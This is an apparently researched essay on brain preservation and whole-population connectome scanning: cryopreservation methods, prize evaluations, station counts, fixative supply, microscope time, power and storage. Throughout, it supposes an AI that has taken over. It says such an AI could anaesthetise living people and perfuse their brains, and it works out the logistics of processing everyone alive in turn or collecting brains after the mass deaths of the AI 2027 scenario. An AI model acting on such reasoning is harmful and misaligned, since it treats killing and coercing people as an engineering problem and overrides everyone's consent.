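Brains could probably be preserved first and scanned later, if fixative reaches the tissue soon enough. Researchers have preserved whole rabbit and pig brains so well that neuroscientists could trace neurons in the samples they imaged, and fixed tissue can be stored for years or decades before scanning. Scanning one human brain would take a fast electron microscope at least 24,000 years, but a team can complete the urgent part of preserving one in less than a day. Nobody has yet published images of a whole human brain preserved to the same standard.

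### Fixing the brain before cooling it

The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy described in 2015. Song, who published as McIntyre at the time, also proposed the injectivity test for preservation. Song and Dever explain that the method combines two techniques with opposite weaknesses. Neuroscientists could chemically fix a brain almost perfectly but had no way to keep it intact for a century. Cryonics organisations, which freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, could keep a brain cold indefinitely but damaged it while filling it with antifreeze.

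In the new method, the team first pumps glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. It bonds neighbouring proteins, which stops all metabolism and makes biological revival impossible with any known technique. The fixed tissue no longer decays quickly, so the team can add antifreeze slowly, up to 65 percent ethylene glycol according to UPI. They then cool the brain to −135 °C, where it sets into a glass without forming ice.

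The antifreeze was the hardest part. Water crosses the blood-brain barrier faster than antifreeze does, so strong antifreeze in the vessels draws water out of the tissue and shrinks it. Song found that even pumping for a very long time didn't prevent this, and had to add a step that makes the barrier more permeable. Getting the whole procedure to work in rabbits took about nine months, while adapting it to the much larger pig brain took one day.

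### How the prize brains were judged

In 2010 Ken Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation offered a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain, with its connectome still traceable, in a form likely to last more than 100 years. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000 to fund it. Song's team won the small-mammal prize with a rabbit in February 2016. The foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* announced that the team had later won the $80,000 large-mammal prize with a pig.

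Hayworth spent three days in the laboratory watching Song preserve, cool, rewarm and cut up both brains. Whenever he had to leave the samples, he sealed them with tamper-proof stickers. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that he inspected the pig brain by eye, found no ice damage, and took away resin-embedded slices. He then pseudo-randomly chose one spot in each of four slices and imaged it in three dimensions with 16-nanometre voxels. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, traced neurons through the images. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary laboratory samples. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing.

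The four finest image blocks add up to about 22,000 cubic micrometres, or one 45,000th of a cubic millimetre. Hayworth imaged several other places and found much the same, so widespread damage is unlikely. But a survey this small could easily miss a patch that the fixative never reached. Nor could anyone follow an axon in these blocks for more than a few hundredths of a millimetre. The foundation wrote that one laboratory demonstration was not enough quality control for using the procedure on people.

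The prize animals received the fixative while alive under anaesthetic, which the law doesn't allow for Nectome's customers. Song's later version, for use after legal death, requires giving a blood thinner beforehand and starting within roughly 12 to 14 minutes. An AI that had taken over would not be bound by those laws, so it could anaesthetise people and use the original version to get good records.

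### Antifreeze without fixative

Leaving out the fixative would keep the brain's molecules closer to their natural state. Fahy's group tried this in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* (2026). They pumped an antifreeze mixture called M22 through rabbit brains, vitrified them, warmed them up, and only then fixed them for the microscope. The group saw no ice damage, but the brains had shrunk so much that the anatomy was distorted and hard to make out.

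A mouse study, *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), measured the shrinkage. Brains fell to 44.5 percent of their normal mass when the researchers raised the antifreeze concentration gradually, and to 55.7 percent when they started at full strength. Alternating the antifreeze with a rehydrating solution kept the mass normal, but the brains then swelled when the team washed the antifreeze out. They settled on a compromise with moderate shrinkage. Thin slices avoid the problem because the antifreeze soaks in directly without crossing the vessel walls. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, lists thin slices of rat hippocampus that looked essentially the same as untreated ones afterwards.

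Fahy's group also tried to reverse the shrinkage by washing out some of the M22 antifreeze before fixing the tissue. With 3 to 5 moles per litre left, the rabbit brains expanded again and clear anatomical features reappeared. With 1 mole per litre left, the tissue was damaged. The group blames the way the M22 was removed and thinks the damage is preventable.

Their human samples came from the man whose brain had two days of low oxygen before death. Partly diluting the antifreeze restored the normal shape of the large cortical neurons. But the group examined the re-expanded human samples only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the thinnest axons are still continuous.

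Shrinkage alone doesn't destroy information. If a brain shrank evenly to 45 percent of its volume, every length would fall to about 77 percent, and a 50-nanometre axon would be about 38 nanometres wide. A scanner would need smaller voxels, but about the same number of them. The danger is that membranes tear as the water leaves, and tears are hard to detect in tightly compressed tissue.

### Soaking the brain in formaldehyde

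The simplest method is to remove the brain and put it in a tub of formaldehyde solution. This needs no pump and still works after the blood vessels have closed, but the fixative has to soak in from the surface. In a 2025 study of this method, Garrood and colleagues cite an experiment in which it took 9 hours to fix rabbit liver to a depth of 5 millimetres. In whole human brains at room temperature, a solution twice as strong penetrated 10 to 20 millimetres in a day. The time needed is roughly proportional to the depth, so the fixative would take between two and five days to reach tissue 45 millimetres down. Fixative that enters through the ventricles, the brain's internal chambers, reaches some deep regions sooner. Refrigeration slows decay but also slows the spread of the fixative.

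The team examined half-brains from 40 donors under a light microscope and found no clear difference between the surface and two deeper regions. Only 2 of 321 areas they checked seemed to have many dead, faded cells, though both were deep in the brain. They used electron microscopes only on the surface, where they could follow all 18 synapses and all 25 insulated axons they selected.

Light microscopes can miss serious damage in preserved brain tissue. Song once examined the outermost tissue of a human brain that had soaked in fixative after a delay. Under a light microscope, all the cells and nerve bundles were visible and nothing looked obviously wrong, but an electron microscope showed that the tissue was full of holes and the synapses were ruined. The deep regions in Garrood and colleagues' study could have similar damage, so soaking whole brains is a poor choice for recording people unless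 better results appear.

Cutting the brain into slabs 1 centimetre thick first would help, because no tissue would be more than 5 millimetres from the fluid. The fixative might then reach all of it in about 9 hours. The cuts would destroy some connections, and fresh tissue is soft and hard to cut cleanly. But today's scanning methods need much thinner slabs anyway, so a superintelligence would have to work out how to cut brains eventually.

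### Setting the brain in resin

A brain set in hard resin could be stored without refrigeration, already in the form that an electron microscope needs. Shawn Mikula's group at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, the runner-up for the small-mammal prize, had stained and embedded whole mouse brains this way. But a human brain is more than 2,500 times heavier than a mouse brain, which weighs less than half a gram.

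According to a reply under Song's post *Less Dead* (2026), resin preserves fine structure but dissolves some of the fats in cell membranes. Treating the tissue with osmium first can hold many of them in place, but nobody knows how to get osmium and resin all the way into a large brain. Cutting the brain into slabs would again be the obvious solution. Stained, embedded slabs would be harder to search for particular proteins later, though, so this method suits an AI that is already sure it needs only the wiring.

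### How cold the archive must be

Fixed brains can be kept for a few years without liquid nitrogen. The ten brains that Garrood and colleagues studied with electron microscopes had been stored in refrigerated fluid for about five weeks to 3.4 years, and longer storage made no visible difference. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, report that fixed tissue can keep much of its structure for decades at refrigerator or room temperature. The ability to label some of its proteins deteriorates sooner.

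The rule that chemical reactions halve in speed with every 10 °C of cooling gives a rough idea of what colder storage adds:

| Storage temperature | Where it has been used | Decay compared with 20 °C | 100 years of storage is like this long at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | Brain banks | 3 times slower | 33 years |
| −20 °C | Garrood and colleagues' whole human brains | 16 times slower | 6 years |
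| −32 °C | Nectome's rat brain | 37 times slower | 2.7 years |
| −135 °C | The prize-winning brains | 46,000 times slower | 19 hours |

The rule probably underestimates the benefit of cold storage. Garrood and colleagues cite fixed brain slices that researchers could still label after more than 20 years in antifreeze at −20 °C. Similar slices had lasted only days in ordinary refrigerated solutions.

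Heat can speed up a test of how well a preserved brain lasts in storage. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* describes such a test on a rat brain. Song put one half in an oven at 60 °C for 12 hours and kept the other at −32 °C. Andrew Critch, who came to inspect the brain, compared four slices from each half and judged the two halves almost equally well preserved.

Song conservatively equates those 12 hours to a week at room temperature. The halving rule gives eight days at 20 °C, or about ten months at −32 °C, far short of the century Nectome plans for. Simulating 100 years at −32 °C would take about two months in the oven. That would be an easy experiment, but Song doesn't mention it. The result would still be only a rough guide, since some reactions speed up with heat much more than others. The test also used a single rat, and Critch's images showed its structure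 but not whether particular molecules had survived.

### Which molecules remain

If a brain's wiring isn't enough to record a mind, the archive's value will depend on which molecules it preserves. Song says aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation keeps virtually all proteins, nucleic acids and fats. Hayworth thinks it probably also preserves the locations and identities of ion channels. The prize judges relied on electron microscope images, so they didn't test these claims.

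Garrood and colleagues describe two kinds of molecular loss during storage in fixative. Some proteins become so tightly bonded to their surroundings that antibodies can no longer attach to them. Other substances, including some fats and small molecules, can wash out or change chemically. The proteins are still there, so a better instrument might identify them, but no future scanner can detect molecules that have washed out.

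If David Glanzman is right that memory depends on RNA and chemical marks on DNA, a fixed brain might still contain the necessary information, but nobody has shown that these molecules and marks survive fixation in enough detail to recover a memory. A superintelligence could hedge by vitrifying some brains without fixative to study the molecules, while fixing everyone else's.

### Time and materials for one brain

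Nectome's demonstration on the rat took nine hours of pumping, first to wash out the blood, then to fix the tissue, and finally to raise the antifreeze concentration slowly. According to Song and Dever, the team did its first pig experiment, in November 2021, in a converted removal van fitted with an operating table, surgical tools, blood filters and a pump. A second truck was packed with drums of washout solution, fixative and antifreeze. Connecting the pig to the pump took 22 minutes, and the team cut this to between four and seven with practice and a redesigned operation. The equipment perfused the whole pig, and a system that treated only the head should need far less fluid.

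Antifreeze can be added after the fixative. Garrood and colleagues pumped formaldehyde into a dog's brain about 20 minutes after death, left the brain in fixative for at least a month, and then soaked samples in antifreeze. After a week at −20 °C, the samples looked about as good as others that had stayed in fixative. In an earlier attempt with less soaking time, ice tore holes in the white matter.

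Soaking whole human brains took about nine months. Each brain went through three baths of 4 to 5 litres, which together used about 4 litres of ethylene glycol and 1.5 kilograms of sugar. The team then put the brains in an ordinary freezer. One taken out after two months was firm but unfrozen, with no visible ice damage, though the team hasn't yet examined any of these brains with an electron microscope. Soaking needs only a tub and a refrigerator, so a preservation station could disconnect each body as soon as its tissue was fixed and start on the next.

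## Could everyone be reached in time?

A superintelligence could preserve nearly everyone if it processed living people in turn over a year or more. Doing it in one year would take about 10 million preservation stations, or roughly a million with a shorter procedure. If most people died within hours of each other, as in *AI 2027*, the robots implied by that scenario would reach at most a few percent of them before their blood vessels closed. The supply of fixative is a much smaller problem than the number of machines.

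### Preserving living people in turn

The United Nations projected a world population of 8.30 billion for July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population*. Preserving that many people in a year means about 22.7 million a day. Ten hours each is a reasonable allowance, since Nectome's rat took nine hours of pumping, and connecting the pump and removing the brain would take most of another hour. The number of stations working around the clock would be

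22.7 million people per day × 10 hours ÷ 24 hours per day ≈ 9.5 million.

Adding antifreeze takes most of the ten hours, but it can wait until the tissue is fixed. Garrood and colleagues pumped fixative into donors' brains for an average of 20 minutes. A station that only connected the pump, fixed the tissue and removed the brain might need about 70 minutes per person. Those donors had been dead for a day or more and the fixative spread unevenly through their brains, so the study can't show whether 20 minutes would be enough for a fresh brain.

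| Who is preserved | People per day | Stations at 10 hours each | Stations at 70 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in one year | 22.7 million | 9.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Everyone, in ten years | 2.3 million | 950,000 | 110,000 |
| Only people who die naturally | 173,000 | 72,000 | 8,400 |

*Brain extraction for fixed tissue banking* (Wolf, Beck and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it took to remove the brains of 105 donors. The average was 44 minutes, and times ranged from 15 to 105 minutes. Opening the skull took more than half of the average time. New technicians settled at 30 to 40 minutes after five to ten cases, and the most experienced technician averaged 29. The saw or chisel damaged the surface of the brain in 62 percent of cases, and the one cut examined under a microscope was about 4.5 millimetres deep, enough to go through the cortex. The fastest technicians didn't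 cause the most damage, so a good machine could probably be both quick and careful. But the paper notes that automating even part of a skull opening is still difficult and expensive in rodents.

Taking living people in turn removes the deadline. A station can anaesthetise someone and start the pump before their circulation stops, so a person who lives a week's journey away just takes longer to collect. The arithmetic depends on people coming when called.

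The main losses would be people who died while waiting. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated with UN figures) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million and births at 132 million. If stations took people in random order over ten years, about 315 million would die before their turn, or nearly 4 percent of today's population. Over one year the figure would be about 30 million. Taking the oldest and sickest first would cut both numbers considerably. A ten-year programme would also have to scan 1.3 billion newborns, which would require about 16 percent more stations.

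### Waiting for natural deaths

An AI could also leave people alone until they died and then preserve them. Statistics Times (2025) uses UN figures to calculate that 172,975 people die each day, or 120 a minute. If preserving each person took ten hours, 72,000 stations could handle them all, provided the stations were always where they were needed. The UN expects annual deaths to nearly double by 2100, which would raise the number of stations needed to about 140,000.

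Being in the right place is much harder. Brain banks often take hours to collect a brain when nobody is waiting at the bedside. *Ex vivo, in situ perfusion protocol for human brain fixation* describes a Spanish university that has an agreement with a funeral company to bring bodies in quickly. The delay between death and pumping in fixative still averaged 7 hours, and the other programmes the paper cites often took more than 10. A team that is ready can start much sooner. *Perfusion fixation in brain banking*, a review, found one group that began within two minutes of death.

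About half of all deaths worldwide happen at home, and in the poorest countries about four in five do. A station in every hospital could therefore reach somewhat less than half of dying people, even if none of those patients died unnoticed. Some home deaths are predictable. *The rise of home death in the COVID-19 pandemic* covers more than 100 million deaths in 32 countries. Cancer caused 20.4 percent of them and dementia 5.8 percent. Death from either can usually be predicted months ahead, but not to the hour, so a machine would have to wait nearby for days or weeks.

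A death that comes with warning can also leave the brain harder to preserve. Garrood and colleagues explain that a long decline can inflame blood vessels, form clots and weaken the blood-brain barrier before the heart stops. A healthy person who dies suddenly may have clearer vessels, but is less likely to have the necessary equipment nearby.

To catch sudden deaths, everyone would need a monitor that raised an alarm when their heart stopped. Nectome's working limit is 12 minutes. If the alarm takes two minutes and connecting the pump takes five, that leaves five minutes for travel, or 5 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour. Putting all the land outside Antarctica within 5 kilometres of a station would take about 2 million stations, plus extra ones in large cities. Aircraft flying at 200 kilometres an hour would cut this to about 190,000. Most of the land is nearly empty, so an AI could reach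 the great majority of people with far fewer stations, but the last few percent would be the most expensive to reach.

This approach is also slow. A child born today might not die for a century, so the archive would take that long to include everyone now alive.

### When nearly everyone dies within hours

In *AI 2027*, most people die within hours in mid-2030. By the end of 2028, factories are making a million robots a month, and the robot economy could double in about a year on its own. If robot production doubled at that pace, the AI would have about 32 million new robots by the time of the deaths, or one for every 260 people.

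If everyone died at the same moment, each robot could start on one person before the 14 minutes ran out, and together they would reach 0.4 percent of the population. If the deaths were spread evenly over six hours and each person took half an hour (five minutes for travel, five to connect the pump and 20 to fix the brain), each robot could treat 12 people, and together they would reach 4.6 percent. Both figures assume that dispatching is perfect and that every robot carries a pump and fixative and has no other work.

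In the scenario, trade with the human economy is expected to make growth faster than a doubling each year. Ten times as many robots would reach 4 percent of people if the deaths were simultaneous and 46 percent in the six-hour case. Reaching everyone would take one robot per person in the first case and about 690 million robots in the second.

A longer deadline would make little difference. Kalfus and colleagues cite a rat study in which washing out the blood improved later flow after delays of up to 50 minutes without cooling, but not after an hour. If the 50-minute limit also applied to people, each robot could treat perhaps two people who died at the same time, instead of one.

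The alternative is to put something in each body beforehand that preserves the brain when the heart stops. It would have to spread fixative through the whole brain without a working circulation. Garrood and colleagues pumped in about 43 grams of formaldehyde per brain, although much of the fluid flowed out again. Nobody has shown that an amount small enough to carry unnoticed would work.

In the sequence *AI 2027* describes, brains would therefore decay too much to be traceable. Robots could still collect them. At an hour per brain, 32 million robots would remove all 8.3 billion in about 11 days. They would reach 14 percent within 36 hours, roughly the average delay for Garrood and colleagues' donors. But most of those donors had been refrigerated, and pumping fluid through them still caused problems. In 14 of 66 heads, tissue suddenly pushed out through the opening for the spinal cord, a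 sign that part of the brain had swollen.

### What cold and quick immersion could save

By the halving rule, the 14-minute limit becomes about three hours at 0 °C, but only for a brain that is already cold when the heart stops. Mid-2030 is summer in the northern hemisphere, where most people live, and a body in a 30 °C room would hardly cool.

Chilling heads quickly could still preserve some coarser structure, such as the recognisable synapses reported in *Honey, I shrunk the brain*. This would help only if a future scanner could reconstruct the damaged wiring between them.

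Dropping brains into fixative is quicker than pumping it in, but the brain has to come out of the skull first. Wolf and colleagues put two human brains in formaldehyde solution with a tracer that shows up on CT scans. They had removed one brain from its skull, and after five days the tracer had soaked several centimetres into it. Hardly any tracer got into the other, which was still in its skull with only the top of the bone and the membrane beneath it taken off. The study tested only one brain of each kind, and formaldehyde may spread further than the tracer because its molecules are much smaller. But an intact skull would presumably keep out even more fixative than an opened one.

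Even if a brain were immersed in fixative immediately, the fixative would not reach most of it within the 14-minute limit. Fixative that takes 9 hours to penetrate 5 millimetres would need at least three hours to get through 3 millimetres of cortex, and days to reach the centre. An AI relying on immersion might preserve much of the local wiring near the surface but lose the long axons that connect distant regions. Cutting the brain into slabs would speed up fixation, but would add another operation for each of several billion brains.

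### Enough fixative for everyone

Garrood and colleagues note that the standard solution, called 10 percent formalin, contains 3.7 percent formaldehyde. They pumped an average of 1.16 litres into each brain, and Wolf and colleagues soaked each brain in about 4 litres. A high estimate is the 5 to 7 litres of a 4 percent solution that *A novel model of acquired hydrocephalus for evaluation of neurosurgical treatments* reports using on each pig.

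| Method | Solution per person | Formaldehyde per person | Formaldehyde for 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping only | 1.16 litres | 43 grams | 360,000 tonnes |
| Pumping, then soaking | 5.2 litres | 190 grams | 1.6 million tonnes |
| Pumping as in the pigs | 5 to 7 litres | 200 to 280 grams | 1.7 to 2.3 million tonnes |

The chemical industry makes very roughly 10 to 20 million tonnes of formaldehyde a year, mostly for glues and plastics. Even the highest estimate of the amount needed is no more than about three months' supply. The prize-winning brains were preserved with glutaraldehyde, which industry makes in much smaller amounts, so an AI that used it instead would have to build new plants.

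Antifreeze could be harder to supply. After the formaldehyde, *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* used antifreeze baths containing about 4 litres of ethylene glycol per brain. Treating everyone's brain this way would take about 37 million tonnes, probably close to a year of world production. But brains fixed with formaldehyde keep for years in a refrigerator, so the antifreeze could arrive later.

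After sudden mass deaths, the difficulty would be having enough fixative nearby, because all of it would have to be in place beforehand. Pumping fixative into everyone's brains and soaking them would take 43 million tonnes of ready-mixed solution. Shipping it as a concentrate would cut that to a tenth.

### Gaps in the record

Some people would be recorded badly even if a machine arrived on time. Dementia destroys neurons and synapses while a person is alive, so a perfect scan would show only what remained. In the 32-country study, dementia caused 18 percent of deaths in Finland. Waiting for natural deaths would mean preserving people with dementia when the damage was greatest, while preserving people in turn would reach many of them before they became ill.

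A stroke destroys some of the tissue a scan would record, and can also keep fixative out of healthy tissue. *Perfusion fixation in brain banking* includes a study in which researchers didn't try to pump fixative through the brain if a donor had clotted brain vessels or a large haemorrhage, and soaked the brain instead. Earlier surgery can cause problems too. Wolf and colleagues couldn't remove one donor's whole brain because part of it had stuck to a surgical mesh in the skull.

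Infants' brains have little myelin, which makes them softer and easier to damage during removal, and their vessels are tiny. A newborn has few memories to lose, but a damaged record could still miss whatever makes one baby's brain different from another's.

If everyone died at once, people at sea, in mountains or at polar stations would be the first to be lost, though they could safely be left until last if everyone were alive and waiting. Mass deaths would also cause car crashes and kitchen fires, and some brains would burn before any robot arrived.

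Nearly everyone who died before the programme began would be impossible to scan, apart from the few whose brains are in brain banks or cryonics facilities. At the current death rate, each year of delay would add about 63 million people to those who could not be scanned.

### Everyone or a sample

Recording only a sample of people avoids almost all of these problems. Preserving a million people in a year would take only about 1,100 stations if each person took ten hours. The AI could choose healthy people who lived nearby, and could record their brain activity before preserving them, which would help it build accurate emulations later.

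A random sample of a million people would represent humanity well but would miss most small groups. Each person would have a 1 in 8,300 chance of being chosen, so the archive would have a 70 percent chance of including at least one speaker of a language with 10,000 speakers, and an 11 percent chance of including anyone from a village of 1,000. The AI could fix this by choosing people from every group.

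A sample of brains would be enough for most kinds of study, and the 32 million robots in *AI 2027* could collect a very large one even if everyone died at once. But revival can bring back only the people whose brains the robots reached in time.

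## How long would eight billion scans take with today's kind of machine?

Scanning everyone alive with today's best electron microscopes would take about 200 trillion years of microscope time. Finishing in ten years would require about 20 trillion microscopes, more than 2,000 for every person, and they would use more power than the Earth receives from the sun. The images would fill the world's existing digital storage hundreds of millions of times over. Even a bare list of everyone's neural connections would fill it about 800 times.

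### Microscopes

With 20-nanometre voxels and a speed of 200 million voxels a second, one 91-beam microscope would take about 24,000 years to image a brain. The whole population would take

24,000 microscope-years × 8.3 billion people ≈ 2 × 10^14 microscope-years.

Scanning everyone in ten years would take 20 trillion microscopes, or about 2,400 per person. With 10-nanometre voxels, it would take 19,000 per person.

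Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a handful of facilities in the world own several high-throughput microscopes of this kind. If there were 100 in total, they would take 240 years to scan one brain. Scanning everyone would take 2 trillion years, more than 140 times the age of the universe.

Mass production would greatly shorten the job, but it would still take at least several centuries. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles and 1.2 billion smartphones a year. If factories made *r* microscopes a year and none ever wore out, the fleet would complete ½*rt*² microscope-years of work in *t* years. The job would then take about 2,100 years at the vehicle rate and nearly 600 at the smartphone rate. But if each microscope lasted only ten years, the fleet would never exceed ten years' output, and the job would take about 220,000 years at the vehicle rate.

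Fixed brains could probably be stored for 2,100 years if they were kept cold enough. By the halving rule, 2,100 years at −135 °C would do about as much damage as 17 days at room temperature. So the ten-year deadline is optional, and an AI with no other use for the brains could take much longer.

The microscopes are also bigger than cars. ZEISS, the German company that makes the 91-beam instruments, lists about 2.4 tonnes of equipment for one of its older models and shows it in a room of 4.6 by 4.2 metres. Twenty trillion of these rooms would cover about two and a half times the Earth's land area, and the equipment would weigh as much as 25,000 years of world steel production. An operator also has to spend up to an hour a day aligning and calibrating each microscope, so robots would have to do that too.

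Slicing the brains would take nearly 2 trillion machines, a tenth of the number of microscopes. By the earlier estimate, 200 slicing machines would need 11.4 years for one brain, so a ten-year programme would need about 230 machines per person.

The newest multi-beam microscope may be faster than the one assumed here. ZEISS advertises more than 3 terabytes of images an hour for its MultiSEM 706, up to four times the speed of earlier models. At one byte per pixel, that is about 830 million pixels a second. Running around the clock at that speed, a ten-year programme would need about 5 trillion microscopes, or 570 per person. But this is the manufacturer's top speed, and earlier models have averaged far below their own top speeds over long projects.

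Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running an advanced electron microscope costs 1,000 to 5,000 dollars an hour. At that rate, one 24,000-year scan would cost between 210 billion and a trillion dollars. Schons gives a lower figure, tens of billions of dollars for each human connectome after the first, assuming cheaper methods and microscopes that are already paid for. Even at 10 billion dollars each, scanning everyone would cost as much as the world economy produces in about 700,000 years. A superintelligence with its own factories wouldn't pay these prices, but it would still need the materials, energy and machine time.

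### Electricity

ZEISS's specifications for the multi-beam microscopes don't include their power consumption. The closest published figure is in ZEISS's *Technical Data and Conformity*, which gives a maximum of 3.7 kilovolt-amperes (at most 3.7 kilowatts) for a conventional electron microscope. The older 91-beam model adds 12 computers just to collect the images, along with more electronics. Ten kilowatts is a reasonable guess for the whole system with cooling, though it could be wrong by a factor of two. One brain would then take

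10 kilowatts × 24,000 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 2.1 terawatt-hours.

World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), enough to scan about 15,000 people. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar generation grew by a record 636 terawatt-hours that year, enough to scan about 300 people.

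Scanning everyone would use about 1.7 × 10^10 terawatt-hours, or around 550,000 years of the world's electricity at the 2025 rate. With 10-nanometre voxels, it would use more than 4 million years' worth.

Heat would also limit a ten-year programme. Twenty trillion microscopes at 10 kilowatts each would draw 200 petawatts (a petawatt is 10^15 watts), more than the roughly 174 petawatts of sunlight that reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere. Nearly all the electricity would end up as heat, which would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Even if the work took 1,000 years, the microscopes would release about 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The effect on the climate would be similar to doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, unless the power came from sunlight that the Earth already absorbs. Building more factories would not solve this, so an AI that wanted to finish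 quickly would need to make the microscopes more efficient or put them in space.

### Storing the images

At 2.4 zettabytes per brain, 10-nanometre images of everyone would come to 2 × 10^31 bytes.

Recent estimates put the world's storage capacity lower than the 16 zettabytes that a 2021 forecast gave for 2025. *Storage Trends & Outlook 2026* (Kaese, 2026), a report from the disk manufacturer Toshiba, cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that capacity will reach nearly 20 zettabytes by 2029, almost double the 2025 level. That implies about 10 zettabytes in 2025, so the raw images of a single brain would take up about a quarter of the world's storage. Figures in *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before* (Monroe, 2025) imply about 6.7 zettabytes in 2024 for businesses and cloud services alone, which fits reasonably well with IDC's total.

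The archive could be much smaller if the AI used coarser voxels, compressed the images, or kept only the wiring. The table includes each archive's weight if stored as DNA, which stores data far more densely than disks do. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported recovering files without errors from DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram.

| What the archive keeps | One person | Everyone (bytes) | Multiple of world storage in 2025 | Everyone's data as DNA |
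|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images at 10 nm | 2.4 zettabytes | 2.0 × 10^31 | 2 billion | 93 million tonnes |
| Raw images at 20 nm | 300 exabytes | 2.5 × 10^30 | 250 million | 12 million tonnes |
| 10 nm images, compressed 128-fold | 19 exabytes | 1.6 × 10^29 | 16 million | 720,000 tonnes |
| 20 nm images, compressed 128-fold | 2.3 exabytes | 1.9 × 10^28 | 1.9 million | 90,000 tonnes |
| Wiring and synaptic strengths only | 1 petabyte | 8.3 × 10^24 | 830 | 39 tonnes |

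The fourth row may be optimistic, because coarser images have less redundant detail for compression to remove. Zanichelli and colleagues also allow for two to three times as much storage to hold backups, which the table leaves out.

A record of one person's wiring would fit in less than 5 milligrams of DNA, but somebody would still have to write all that data into molecules and read it back. Erlich and Zielinski stored only about 2 megabytes in DNA, and one person's wiring is half a billion times as much data.

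Storing the raw images of one brain would take about 1.4 kilograms of DNA at 20 nanometres, roughly the weight of the brain itself, and about 11 kilograms at 10 nanometres. If the goal is to keep every visible detail and there is no hurry to use it, the preserved brain may be the most compact archive available.

Ordinary disks could hold the wiring, but only if the disk industry expanded enormously. Each person would need 42 disks of 24 terabytes each. Kaese reports that disks of that size use less than 0.4 watts per terabyte, so keeping them all spinning could take up to 3.3 terawatts, about 90 percent of the world's average electricity supply in 2025. The disks could stay switched off when nobody was reading them.

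Making the disks would take far longer than ten years at present rates. Judging by Monroe's figures, manufacturers shipped about 1.7 zettabytes of business and cloud storage in 2024. At that rate, they would need nearly 5,000 years to supply enough for the wiring archive. The archive would be about 40 times as large as all the business and cloud storage that Monroe expects to exist in 2050. Monroe also assumes that owners replace their equipment every five years, so the AI would have to keep copying the archive onto new disks.

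The cost looks less extreme. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* refers to an estimate that the 7.9 zettabytes of capacity installed in 2021 cost 370 billion dollars. At that price, storing everyone's wiring would cost about 390 trillion dollars, or three to four years of world economic output. Storage for the wiring is closer to what human industry could provide than any other resource in this calculation.

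### What deleting the images would lose

To keep only the wiring, the AI would have to trace the neurons as the images came in and then delete the images. A ten-year programme scanning at 20 nanometres would produce about 8 zettabytes of raw images a second, enough to fill all the world's storage in a little over a second. Each site would therefore have to compress or process its own images almost immediately.

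Deleting the raw scan data is risky while nobody knows which details an emulation needs. A one-petabyte record of the wiring leaves out the number of vesicles at each synapse, the shapes of the surrounding glia and the exact thickness of every branch. The AI also couldn't correct a tracing mistake it discovered later, because the data showing the right path would be gone.

The AI could reduce this risk by keeping full images for a sample of people. Compressed 10-nanometre images of a million brains would take up 1.9 × 10^25 bytes, a little over twice the storage needed for the wiring of the entire population. Researchers could use the sample to work out which details matter in general.

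The other brains could stay in cold storage until then. Scanning with today's microscopes would take so long that a few decades of research would be a short delay by comparison.

### Computing power for tracing

The computing power needed for the tracing is hard to estimate because research teams report it in different ways or not at all. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that teams should publish the number of operations per cubic micrometre. Without such figures, one can start an estimate from the size of a typical network.

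Segmentation software usually runs the images through a convolutional neural network, which recalculates each voxel from its neighbours in a series of layers. Suppose a layer takes 32 numbers from each voxel in a 3 × 3 × 3 block and combines them into 32 new numbers for the voxel in the middle. Each combination involves a multiplication and an addition, so the layer performs

27 voxels × 32 × 32 × 2 ≈ 55,000 operations per voxel.

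Eighteen such layers require about a million operations per voxel, or 1.5 × 10^26 for the 1.5 × 10^20 voxels of one brain at 20 nanometres. An H100, the Nvidia chip used earlier to estimate the cost of running an emulation, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40 percent of its top speed. One chip would therefore need about 12,000 years to process one brain. Eight billion brains would take about 10^14 chip-years, so even 100 million H100s would need about a million years.

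At 700 watts per chip, segmenting one brain would take about 0.07 terawatt-hours, a few percent of the energy needed to image it. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* puts data centres' annual electricity use at 788 terawatt-hours. If all of that went to the chips, they could segment about 11,000 brains a year.

This estimate is probably low. It assumes that the network processes each voxel once, but the flood-filling network used for H01, the cubic millimetre of human cortex, processes overlapping blocks many times. The estimate also leaves out aligning the slices and finding the synapses.

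H01 provides a rough check. Its automated reconstruction used thousands of TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 of them ran for a month, each a tenth as fast as an H100. Scaling to a whole brain, and allowing for H01's much smaller voxels, gives roughly 600,000 H100-years, about 50 times the first estimate. The chips would then use nearly twice as much electricity as the microscopes. The month and the relative speed are guesses, so this shows only that computing could be as big a problem as imaging.

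Software would also have to do practically all of the proofreading, and its computing needs would come on top of those for segmentation.

### Which inputs matter most

| Input | Value used | Basis | Plausible alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8.3 billion | United Nations projection | A few percent more or less | A few percent on everything |
| Brain volume | 1,200 cm³ | Zanichelli and colleagues | 1,000 to 1,400 cm³ | Up to 17 percent either way |
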